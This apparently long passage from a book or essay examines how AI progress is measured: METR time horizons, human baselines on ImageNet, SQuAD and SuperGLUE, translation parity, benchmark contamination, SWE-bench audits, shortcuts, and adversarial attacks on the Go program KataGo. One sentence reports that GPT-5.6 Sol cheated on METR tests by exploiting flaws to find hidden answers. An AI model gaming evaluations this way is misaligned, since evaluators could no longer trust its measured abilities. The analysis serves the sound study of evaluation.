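Two years later Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and lost. AI researchers were delighted, because he had emphasized an earlier program's loss to a ten-year-old and had written that no program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had never said that a machine couldn't improve. His defence was fair, but the loss still weakened his argument. He had suggested that finding the promising moves took a human kind of awareness, and Mac Hack found enough of them with explicit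 rules to beat him.

Dreyfus's loss to a chess program didn't show that his wider argument was wrong. He doubted that progress on tasks like chess would lead to general intelligence.

### Thirty-five moves a turn

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill assessed AI for the Science Research Council. He blamed many of the field's disappointments after its early successes on the *combinatorial explosion*, the way the number of possibilities multiplies with each further step.

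In chess, for example, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means considering 35 × 35 × 35 × 35 lines of play, or about 1.5 million. Looking eight moves ahead means considering more than 2 trillion. A computer that checked a million lines a second would finish the four-move search in 1.5 seconds and the eight-move search in 26 days. Someone who had seen only the four-move program might easily suppose that the eight-move one was twice as hard.

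Programmers could avoid some of this work by not examining every move. In tournament play, Mac Hack considered about 15 moves at each of the first two turns and then 9, 9 and 7, which makes roughly 128,000 lines, compared with 52 million for a full search to the same depth. A program can also drop a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. If it happens to try the best moves first, it can search eight moves ahead by examining about 3 million positions, with no loss of accuracy.

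Lighthill knew that such methods helped, but he argued that they depended on knowledge of the particular problem, which people had to supply. That was a fair description of the programs he reviewed, but it didn't follow that machines would never acquire the knowledge themselves. The British government nevertheless ended support for AI research at all but two universities based on his report, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes.

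In 1966, a US committee concluded that there was no prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the government cancelled funding for translation projects. DARPA, the US military's research agency, reduced its AI spending in the 1970s. In each case, sponsors had paid for a promised result, early demonstrations raised their hopes, and reviewers eventually compared the programs with what had been promised.

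Developers of expert systems accepted Lighthill's point about knowledge and built a business on it. They interviewed specialists and turned what they learned into hundreds or thousands of "if this, then that" rules for one narrow job. MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics, did well against specialists in a formal evaluation. R1, which configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

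These savings were real, but the method was hard to extend. Each new rule could interfere with the old ones, so larger systems needed constant maintenance, and programs couldn't handle cases outside their rules. Companies had also bought expensive specialised computers for this work, and in the late 1980s cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, in 1981, but by the time the project's parallel machines for logical inference were ready, they had little advantage over ordinary processors.

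Muehlhauser's impression is that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about narrow, commercially useful programs. If he is right, we can learn a lot about overselling software from the bust that followed, but not much about forecasts of general intelligence.

### A trend instead of a demonstration

Simon had a few programs and no measurements of how fast they were improving. A forecaster today can reply to Dreyfus that extrapolating from a trend differs from extrapolating from one demonstration, because a trend has a rate that later measurements can show to be wrong.

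The most influential such trend comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They wanted one scale for very weak and very strong models, which no single benchmark could provide. They combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that take a whole working day (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*).

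METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task. For each agent it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of human time. The curve can take the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon.

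Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and *b* is 1. It would succeed on 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, and would reach 99 per cent only on tasks shorter than two and a half minutes. An agent with a four-hour horizon can therefore fail quite often on much shorter tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Among tasks as long as the horizon, an agent's chance of success varies rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

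In the original study, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revision that used 228 tasks instead of 170 and gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year, compared with threefold when it doubles every seven months.

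Some forecasts based on the trend have already failed, mostly because they were too cautious. Early in 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and growth at the 2019 to 2025 rate would have brought it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR soon wrote, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. In February METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours.

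That estimate was very uncertain, though. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little to establish its upper limit. Lee quotes METR's David Rein stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

METR warned in May that measured time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. It had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in the test to find hidden answers, and its measured time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated those runs.

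### Is human time the right scale?

Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but thinks the exercise rests on the flawed premise that human completion time measures difficulty. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand, for instance, takes a person a long time, but a calculator program does it instantly.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested whether the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, before the later doublings, which probably makes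 progress look faster in any trend that starts in those years.

Nathan Witkin makes a broader objection in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR's tasks are scored automatically, rarely punish a single mistake, and involve no other people or agents. When METR's researchers rated the tasks for messiness, no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Witkin also reports that about a third of the tasks in the largest set have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

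Witkin criticizes the human completion times even more harshly. They came from roughly three successful attempts per task, mostly by people METR's staff knew professionally. METR paid these people by the hour, so slower workers earned more. It also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, as Witkin acknowledges, which must have offset some of that incentive, but the small sample is harder to excuse.

Errors in the human times can matter more for the horizons than for the doubling time. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is also twice as long, but the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several sources of error in the human times. None of these tests changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by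 a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analyst couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people, which might change the doubling time too.

Witkin is therefore right that nobody should read the graph's "12 hours" as a fact about software engineers in general. His claim that we can learn almost nothing from the graph is too strong, because most of his complaints about the human times do not undermine the rate of improvement. His complaint about unrealistic tasks is more serious, and METR largely agrees with it. METR says that the horizon is closer to what a new hire with little background could do in the time than to a day's work by an experienced employee, and that agents do worse when people judge their work as a whole. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. Its November update added more open-ended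 tasks, and models remained weaker where the work required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The same models at work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

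Some of that gap comes from how the comparison was made. Naam compared the company figures with estimates derived from a separate index of AI capability, not with horizons METR had measured for the same models. He also acknowledges that an expert who knows the field might finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. A tenfold difference would account for most of the 33-fold gap.

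A fixed 33-fold gap would also matter less than it seems, because it is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's latest rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on real work rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. From March to October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each month's pair of success rates, with three and six hours as typical lengths for the two groups, gives a 50 per cent horizon that rises from a little under an hour to about two hours and twenty minutes, doubling roughly every five months. The 80 per cent horizon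 rises only from about 13 minutes to 17.

Two groups of tasks provide very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of task lengths that OpenAI reported. Still, the calculation suggests how both sides could be reading the evidence correctly. OpenAI's agents were succeeding at much longer tasks than before, with task length growing at a rate close to METR's trend, but the length of task they could do reliably had hardly changed.

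## Compared with whom: how human baselines are made

METR's time horizons depend on how quickly a few hired professionals finished its tasks. Any claim that a machine outdoes people also depends on which people the testers pick and how they test them. These choices can easily make the human baseline too low or too high.

Researchers make several decisions when they create a human baseline, and any of them can change whether the machine or the people score higher. They first choose whom to test, which may be themselves, specialists, or anonymous workers from a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. They decide how much practice and pay these people get, how long they have for each question, and what they can look up. Having people answer an entire benchmark is expensive, so researchers often use a sample of the questions. Finally, they choose how to combine several people's answers into one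 score.

### The 5.1 per cent human

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, and researchers used part of it for an annual contest from 2010 to 2017. For each photograph, a program could name up to five of 1,000 categories, and it was marked correct if one of them matched the official label. GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry in 2014, got 6.7 per cent wrong.

For *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) built a web page to test how well people could label photographs. It showed each photograph next to the list of categories, with 13 example pictures per category. Untrained people found this extremely hard, often because they didn't know that the right category was on the list, so the researchers relied on two people who had practised. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got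 5.1 per cent wrong. The second practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0 per cent wrong.

The first person got 5.1 per cent of their images wrong, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8 per cent on the same images. On the second person's images, GoogLeNet got 5.8 per cent wrong, a much lower error rate than the person's. The 5.1 per cent became the "human" score on ImageNet, although it came from one person.

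In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues reported an error of 4.94 per cent in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* and claimed to be the first to publish a result that surpassed humans on this contest. They also wrote that the result did not show machine vision to be better in general, and that their program still made mistakes on images that people find easy. Later accounts tend to leave out how few people were tested for the comparison. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives the error of "a trained human" as about 5 per cent.

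### Luck with the questions, and luck with the people

A lead of 0.16 points could easily be luck, because anyone's score would change a little with a different sample of questions. If someone gets a proportion *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that. For a score of 90 per cent on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 points, and the margin is about 6 points either way. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 3,500 questions.

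The ImageNet annotator's error rate of 5.1 per cent was measured on 1,500 images, which gives it a margin of error of about 1.1 points, roughly seven times the leading program's advantage in 2015. By 2017 the winning program's error rate was down to 2.25 per cent. The gap was then too large to be explained by chance in which images were selected, so programs did outscore this annotator under the contest's rules.

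The margin accounts only for chance in which images were chosen. It would shrink almost to nothing if the same annotator labelled a million images, but the baseline would still describe one person. The two annotators in 2014 differed by about 7 points, which suggests that the choice of person mattered far more than the choice of images.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues made a much more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Five of the researchers trained on 3,000 images, using their own 400-page guide to the categories and advice from a dog-show judge on the harder breeds. Each then labelled 2,000 test images, which typically took 36 hours.

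Shankar and colleagues also changed the scoring, allowing one guess and accepting any label that was true of the picture. Nearly a fifth of the original images have more than one correct label, since a photograph of a desk may also show a screen and a mug, so accepting only one label can mark a correct guess wrong. Allowing five guesses is too lenient, because a program that can recognise a turtle but not tell one kind from another can name all five kinds on the list.

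On 1,000 images from the original collection, the five people scored between 91.9 and 97.3 per cent, with an average of 95.2. The best program of 2020 scored 95.5, narrowly above that average but below three of the five people. The programs of early 2015 were 3 to 9 points behind the people. The second 1,000 images came from a newer collection, which four of the paper's authors had made earlier by nearly the same method as the original. On these, each person's score changed by less than a point, but the program's score dropped to 89.6 per cent, below all five people.

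The researchers compared the programs' answers with their own, and they had also written the answer key. As a precaution, the three who had seen the test images before waited six months before training. The other two had never seen the images. When the group reviewed the answers, they mixed the programs' answers with their own and did not look up which were theirs. The two who were new to the images still beat the best program, though one of them only barely did so on the original images.

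The 2015 claim was therefore wrong about well-trained people, though probably right about everyone else. Few people can tell more than a hundred breeds of dog apart, and even someone who had practised on 100 images got 12 per cent wrong.

### Thirteen questions

In January 2018 news outlets reported that machines had become better than people at reading. The evidence came from SQuAD, a benchmark in which the reader answers a question by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. An entry from the Chinese company Alibaba gave exactly the expected words 82.44 per cent of the time, compared with 82.30 per cent for people. The test had around 9,500 questions, so the lead was about 13 questions. People were still ahead by more than two points on SQuAD's second official measure, which gave partial credit for overlapping words.

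Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) explain in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* where the human score on SQuAD came from. At least three crowd workers answered each question, and SQuAD's designers treated one answer as the human attempt and the others as the answer key. The designers paid $9 an hour and advised workers to do five questions in two minutes. If the attempt was "in 1066" and the key contained only "1066", the attempt did not count as an exact match. The score therefore measures how often hurried workers chose the same words, which is less often than they understood the paragraph.

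The best systems later led people by 8.3 points on this version of SQuAD, which is far too much to put down to luck. They had become much better than a hurried worker at predicting which words other workers would choose. (Whether this was reading is a separate question, since an irrelevant extra sentence could mislead many SQuAD systems.)

### Five raters and one answer key

Declerck and colleagues also examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. The best systems outscored people on six of them. BoolQ, one of the ten, asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage. People answered 100 of its questions and got 89 per cent right, while the systems answered all 3,245 and the best got 92.4 per cent. The margin of error on the human score is about 6 points, larger than the 3.4-point lead, so the lead is weak evidence that the best system outperforms people on this test.

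The 89 per cent is also not the score of a typical person. Five workers answered each question, and the designers took the majority answer. Suppose five raters are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410
- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.328

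The total is 0.942, so the panel is right 94 per cent of the time, although no member is right more than 80 per cent of the time. A system that scored 90 per cent would do better than every member but worse than the panel. For another of the ten tests, Word in Context, the designers averaged individual scores instead and got 80 per cent. So SuperGLUE's human baseline is a panel on some tests and a typical individual on others.

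Real panels gain less than this because people tend to get the same questions wrong. If all five always made the same mistakes, the panel would be right only 80 per cent of the time. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which combined five people's judgements of image labels, a method that estimated how error-prone each person was worked better than a simple majority, which counts every vote equally.

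Pay on SuperGLUE ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay made some people careless. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the tests at higher pay to check.

The researchers have firmer evidence that some official answers are wrong. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". In another test, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked incorrect. At a conference in Copenhagen, they gave 25 people six questions from Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The majority disagreed with the official answer on three of the six. The researchers had chosen those questions, so the result doesn't estimate how often people would disagree across the whole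 test.

Mistakes like these may not affect people and machines equally. A system trained on thousands of examples from the same source can learn the habits of the people who wrote the answers, including the bad ones, but a person who sees a few examples cannot. An earlier study that Declerck and colleagues cite kept only the questions on which all five human annotators agreed, and this shifted the comparison by more than 3 points in people's favour.

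Faulty answer keys can also make machines look worse than they are. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed the remaining mistakes of the best ImageNet programs and found that nearly half were not mistakes. Human reviewers judged about another 40 per cent to be obviously wrong. Declerck and colleagues therefore conclude that there was no real evidence either that the language models of 2023 were superhuman or that people were still better.

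### When people are also the judges

Translation has no single right answer, so people have to judge the translations as well as produce them. In March 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues) reported that Microsoft's system had matched professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with an English translation and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The researchers defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the ratings of human and machine translations. The system was also rated significantly higher than non-professional translators.

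Under this definition, a careless evaluator could establish parity by collecting very few ratings, because a small enough study will hardly ever find a significant difference. It would be better to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then show that the real difference is smaller. Hassan and colleagues were careful in other ways, limiting the claim to Chinese-to-English news and pointing out that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors.

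Two groups soon repeated the comparison with different judges. Samuel Läubli and colleagues (2018) asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's translations and the human ones. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, they chose the machine's version 50 per cent of the time and the human one 41 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance. When judging whole articles, they chose the human version 52 per cent of the time and the machine's 37 per cent. Some mistakes can't be seen in a single sentence, such as giving the same company two different names. The judges also found the human versions more fluent, both in single sentences and in whole articles.

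Antonio Toral and colleagues (2018) found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling the human translations from the machine's. They also noticed that about half of the "Chinese" articles had been translated from English, and translations are often simpler than original writing. When they used only articles first written in Chinese, the evidence no longer supported parity.

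*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) accordingly advises evaluators to use professional judges, whole documents and source texts that are not themselves translations. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) describes a similar re-test of several claims from a 2019 translation contest. Most failed, but the claim of parity in English-to-German news translation held up under the stricter conditions.

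### One exam score, four rankings

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated version of the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. A percentile is the share of some group that scored lower, so the same score can have a different percentile in a different group. Eric Martínez (2024) kept GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 and recalculated its percentile.

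| Compared with | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| People sitting the exam in February | About 90th percentile | Not estimated |
| People sitting it in July | Below the 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Many February candidates are retaking the exam because they failed in July, and they score well below the rest. People who heard "90th percentile" probably imagined a machine that could outdo nine out of ten lawyers. The last row is closest to that comparison, and it shows GPT-4 slightly below the middle overall and near the bottom on essays. Martínez estimated these ranks by making assumptions about how scores are distributed.

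The recalculation did not change GPT-4's score, which was high enough to pass in every state that used this exam, so concluding from the table that GPT-4 had done badly would be just as misleading.

### What to report about the people

Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models and offer a checklist that covers designing the baseline, recruiting people, testing, analysis and reporting. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists the common faults that such reviews have found: small groups of people chosen because they were easy to recruit, different questions for people and machines, and no statement of uncertainty.

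Declerck and colleagues want researchers to state how many people took part, their background, expertise and pay, and what training and instructions they received. They also want researchers to explain how they combined the answers and to release each person's answers separately. Outsiders could then calculate the average, the best individual score and the majority vote themselves, instead of relying on the one the researchers chose.

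In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose similar rules for companies that test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A company should describe the people it tested, how it recruited them, how it got them to do their best and how the human test differed from the model's. If it tested nobody, it should explain why and offer another comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three companies' spring 2025 reports against these rules. All three reports gave some of these details, but inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of them.

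A checklist can't prevent every misunderstanding. Russakovsky and colleagues would have done well on most of these points in 2014, since they reported both annotators, their training, the time they took and a significance test. People still came to treat the 5.1 per cent as the score of "humans" in general. Anyone who cites a baseline should also say who was in it.

### A scale for the whole population

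Romero and colleagues propose replacing the single baseline with a scale based on everyone alive. The difficulty of a question would depend on the proportion *p* of the world's population that could answer it, according to

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

where *L* is the level and *B* is the base of the logarithm. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. There are separate scales for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, and the researchers estimate *B* for each from human test results. They could then say how rare an ability is among people, and would not need to call a system "human-level" or "superhuman" on a whole benchmark.

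Nobody has tested a fair sample of the world's population on these questions, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate how the whole world would do. They draw on results from international school tests, open reasoning tests and a large British health study, and give the model details of who took each test and how many got each question right. The model's estimates allow for age, schooling and what people forget after leaving school. To check the method, the researchers have the model predict a full group's results from those of a subgroup, and they report small errors for the best versions.

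That check covers only people who took the tests. A model might accurately predict one group of pupils' scores from another's and still be badly wrong about adults who never went to school, and no results exist to check those predictions against. The highest levels are also hard to calibrate, because a sample of a few thousand people will probably include nobody with one-in-100,000 ability.

Even a perfect scale would need careful reading, because an ability that is rare in the whole population may be common among specialists. This matters most for knowledge, where Romero and colleagues find that current AI ranks higher relative to people than it does on other abilities.

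### When the typical professional is enough

A machine can matter without beating the best people, because most work goes to ordinary professionals. A company with 10,000 product descriptions to translate compares software with the translators it can afford to hire, not with the best translator alive. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may be comparing legal software with no help at all. A system that reliably did as well as the typical professional could change a whole occupation, even if the best tenth remained far ahead.

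The claim should then be about typical professionals, and they should form the baseline. Hurried crowd workers would set the standard too low, and five researchers who have spent months learning dog breeds would set it too high.

The right comparison may also be with people who use the machine. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise the convention of calling a problem solved once a system working alone beats people working alone. They want more tests of people and AI working together, although they accept that some systems, such as self-driving cars, also need testing on their own. They cite research showing that a more accurate system can make the team less useful, because people find it harder to predict when the system will be wrong. But a translation system might also beat translators who work without it and still do worse than translators who use it. A company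 that had tested only the first comparison might not find this out until after it had dismissed its translators.

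## What a test score measures: leaked answers, shortcuts and hidden weaknesses

Even when a machine is compared with the right people, the test may measure something other than the ability in question. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s because they could not measure traits such as anxiety directly, as they could height. A typing test raises little doubt about validity, because typing is both the task and the ability being measured. There is more doubt when people treat a score on school maths problems as a measure of "reasoning", because a machine might get the answers some other way.

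A test score can be an accurate count of right answers and still be misleading about a machine's ability. The answers may have been in the machine's training data, which is called *contamination*. The machine may have used a *shortcut*, a cue that gives the right answer on the test without the ability being tested. Or it may have the ability but also a serious weakness that the test's questions don't cover.

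### Leaked answers

Developers collect training text from the web, which also contains most benchmarks, along with papers and forum posts that discuss the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that a whole field can become fitted to a test that never leaked. If researchers keep only the methods that raise a score, after a few years the surviving methods will suit that test in particular.

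Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has trained on a test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to the press reports it relies on, OpenAI paid for the benchmark, the two organisations did not disclose this until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The public had no way to check whether OpenAI kept its promise, though none of this is evidence that it didn't.

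The most direct check for contamination is to write fresh questions of the same kind. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the old questions and gets a share *a* of the others right. Its score *s* on the old questions is then

*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*

If the model scores 72 per cent on the old questions and 60 per cent on the fresh ones, *a* is 0.6 and *m* is (0.72 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.3. The model has probably memorised the answers to about three in ten of the old questions. This assumes that the fresh questions are as hard as the old ones, which the tester can check by giving both sets to people. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason.

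Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. Testers change the names or numbers in a problem and see whether the score drops. A drop could mean that the model had memorized the answers, but models can also be sensitive to wording in questions they have never seen (whether that shows a lack of understanding is a separate dispute). A steady score doesn't rule out a leak either, since a model that learned the method from a leaked solution can apply it to new numbers.

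Some test owners keep all or part of their question set private. This works as long as the questions stay secret, but it also stops outsiders from checking them for mistakes, which are common.

### What OpenAI found in two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of how well AI models program. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and nothing else has broken. Many tasks in the original collection were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

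In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the 500 as well, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI staff had noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the software in question, had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1.

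OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited a task and its fix from the task's identification number alone. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed some of them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for such hints and manually reviewed the strongest examples.

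This is good evidence that all three models were trained on some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much of any model's score came from memory. OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the test may be right, but the published examples aren't enough to establish it.

The same audit found errors that made models look worse than they were. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests, for example, tried to load a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix failed if it used another name. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

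The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. The 82 faulty tasks it found are about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, and it did not audit the other 362. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 six months earlier, so slow progress near the top was weak evidence that the models had reached a limit.

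OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a panel of software engineers judged 249 broken. From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is faulty.

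If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70 per cent. The best model scored 80.3, so it must have passed about a third of the broken tasks or more. Some of these have tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1 per cent. On other broken tasks, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it. A score of 80 per cent on such a benchmark could therefore be too high or too low, and only a check of the individual tasks would show which.

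### Right answers from the wrong cue

Fresh questions won't expose a shortcut if they contain the same cue as the old ones. Two experiments from the 2010s show how much such shortcuts could affect the scores of systems at the time.

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford University tested 16 published systems on SQuAD, the reading test whose human baseline came from hurried crowd workers. They ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question was which quarterback had been 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the right answer was John Elway. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback, Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading system answered "Jeff Dean".

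The systems' average score, with partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75 to 36 per cent. People lost points too, but far fewer. Many systems seem to have looked for a phrase of the right type, such as a name, close to words that resembled the question. This method works very well on ordinary SQuAD paragraphs, which rarely contain a second passage that matches the question so well.

Jia and Liang also retrained one system on paragraphs with a misleading sentence added at the end. It then did well on such paragraphs, apparently because it had learned to ignore the last sentence. When they put the added sentence at the beginning and changed the style of the false answers, the system did nearly as badly as it had before retraining.

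John Zech and colleagues (2018) found a shortcut in a neural network they had trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The network scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana.

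About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health, so where an X-ray came from was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues calculated that rating every Mount Sinai X-ray as more suspicious than every National Institutes of Health one, without looking at any lungs, would score 0.86. They also showed that a network could identify the institution from the image almost every time, using signs such as the metal markers that technicians place in the picture.

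The detector had learned something about pneumonia, because it still scored well above chance in Indiana, where the hospital markers were no help. But a hospital that bought it because of the 0.93 would have found that it performed worse than expected. The usual precaution, testing on X-rays the network hadn't seen, did not reveal the problem because those X-rays came from the same places as the training set. Testers need data from somewhere else, or a version of the test without the suspected cue, as when Pfungst used blinkers on Clever Hans.

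### The Go program that lost to a trick

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Later programs were much stronger. By 2022 the best publicly available one was KataGo, which learned mainly by playing millions of games against itself and played far better than the best professionals.

Match results measure *average-case* performance, or how well a player does against the opponents it usually meets. They are a poor measure of *worst-case* performance, or how well it does against the opponent that suits it least. Suppose a program has a fatal weakness that comes up by chance in one game in 100,000. A test of 10,000 games would miss it about 90 per cent of the time (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905). But an opponent who knows about the weakness can steer every game towards it.

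Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for such weaknesses. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While choosing a move, it could query KataGo's neural network for its reply to any position, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers. It started from random play and faced weak versions of KataGo first.

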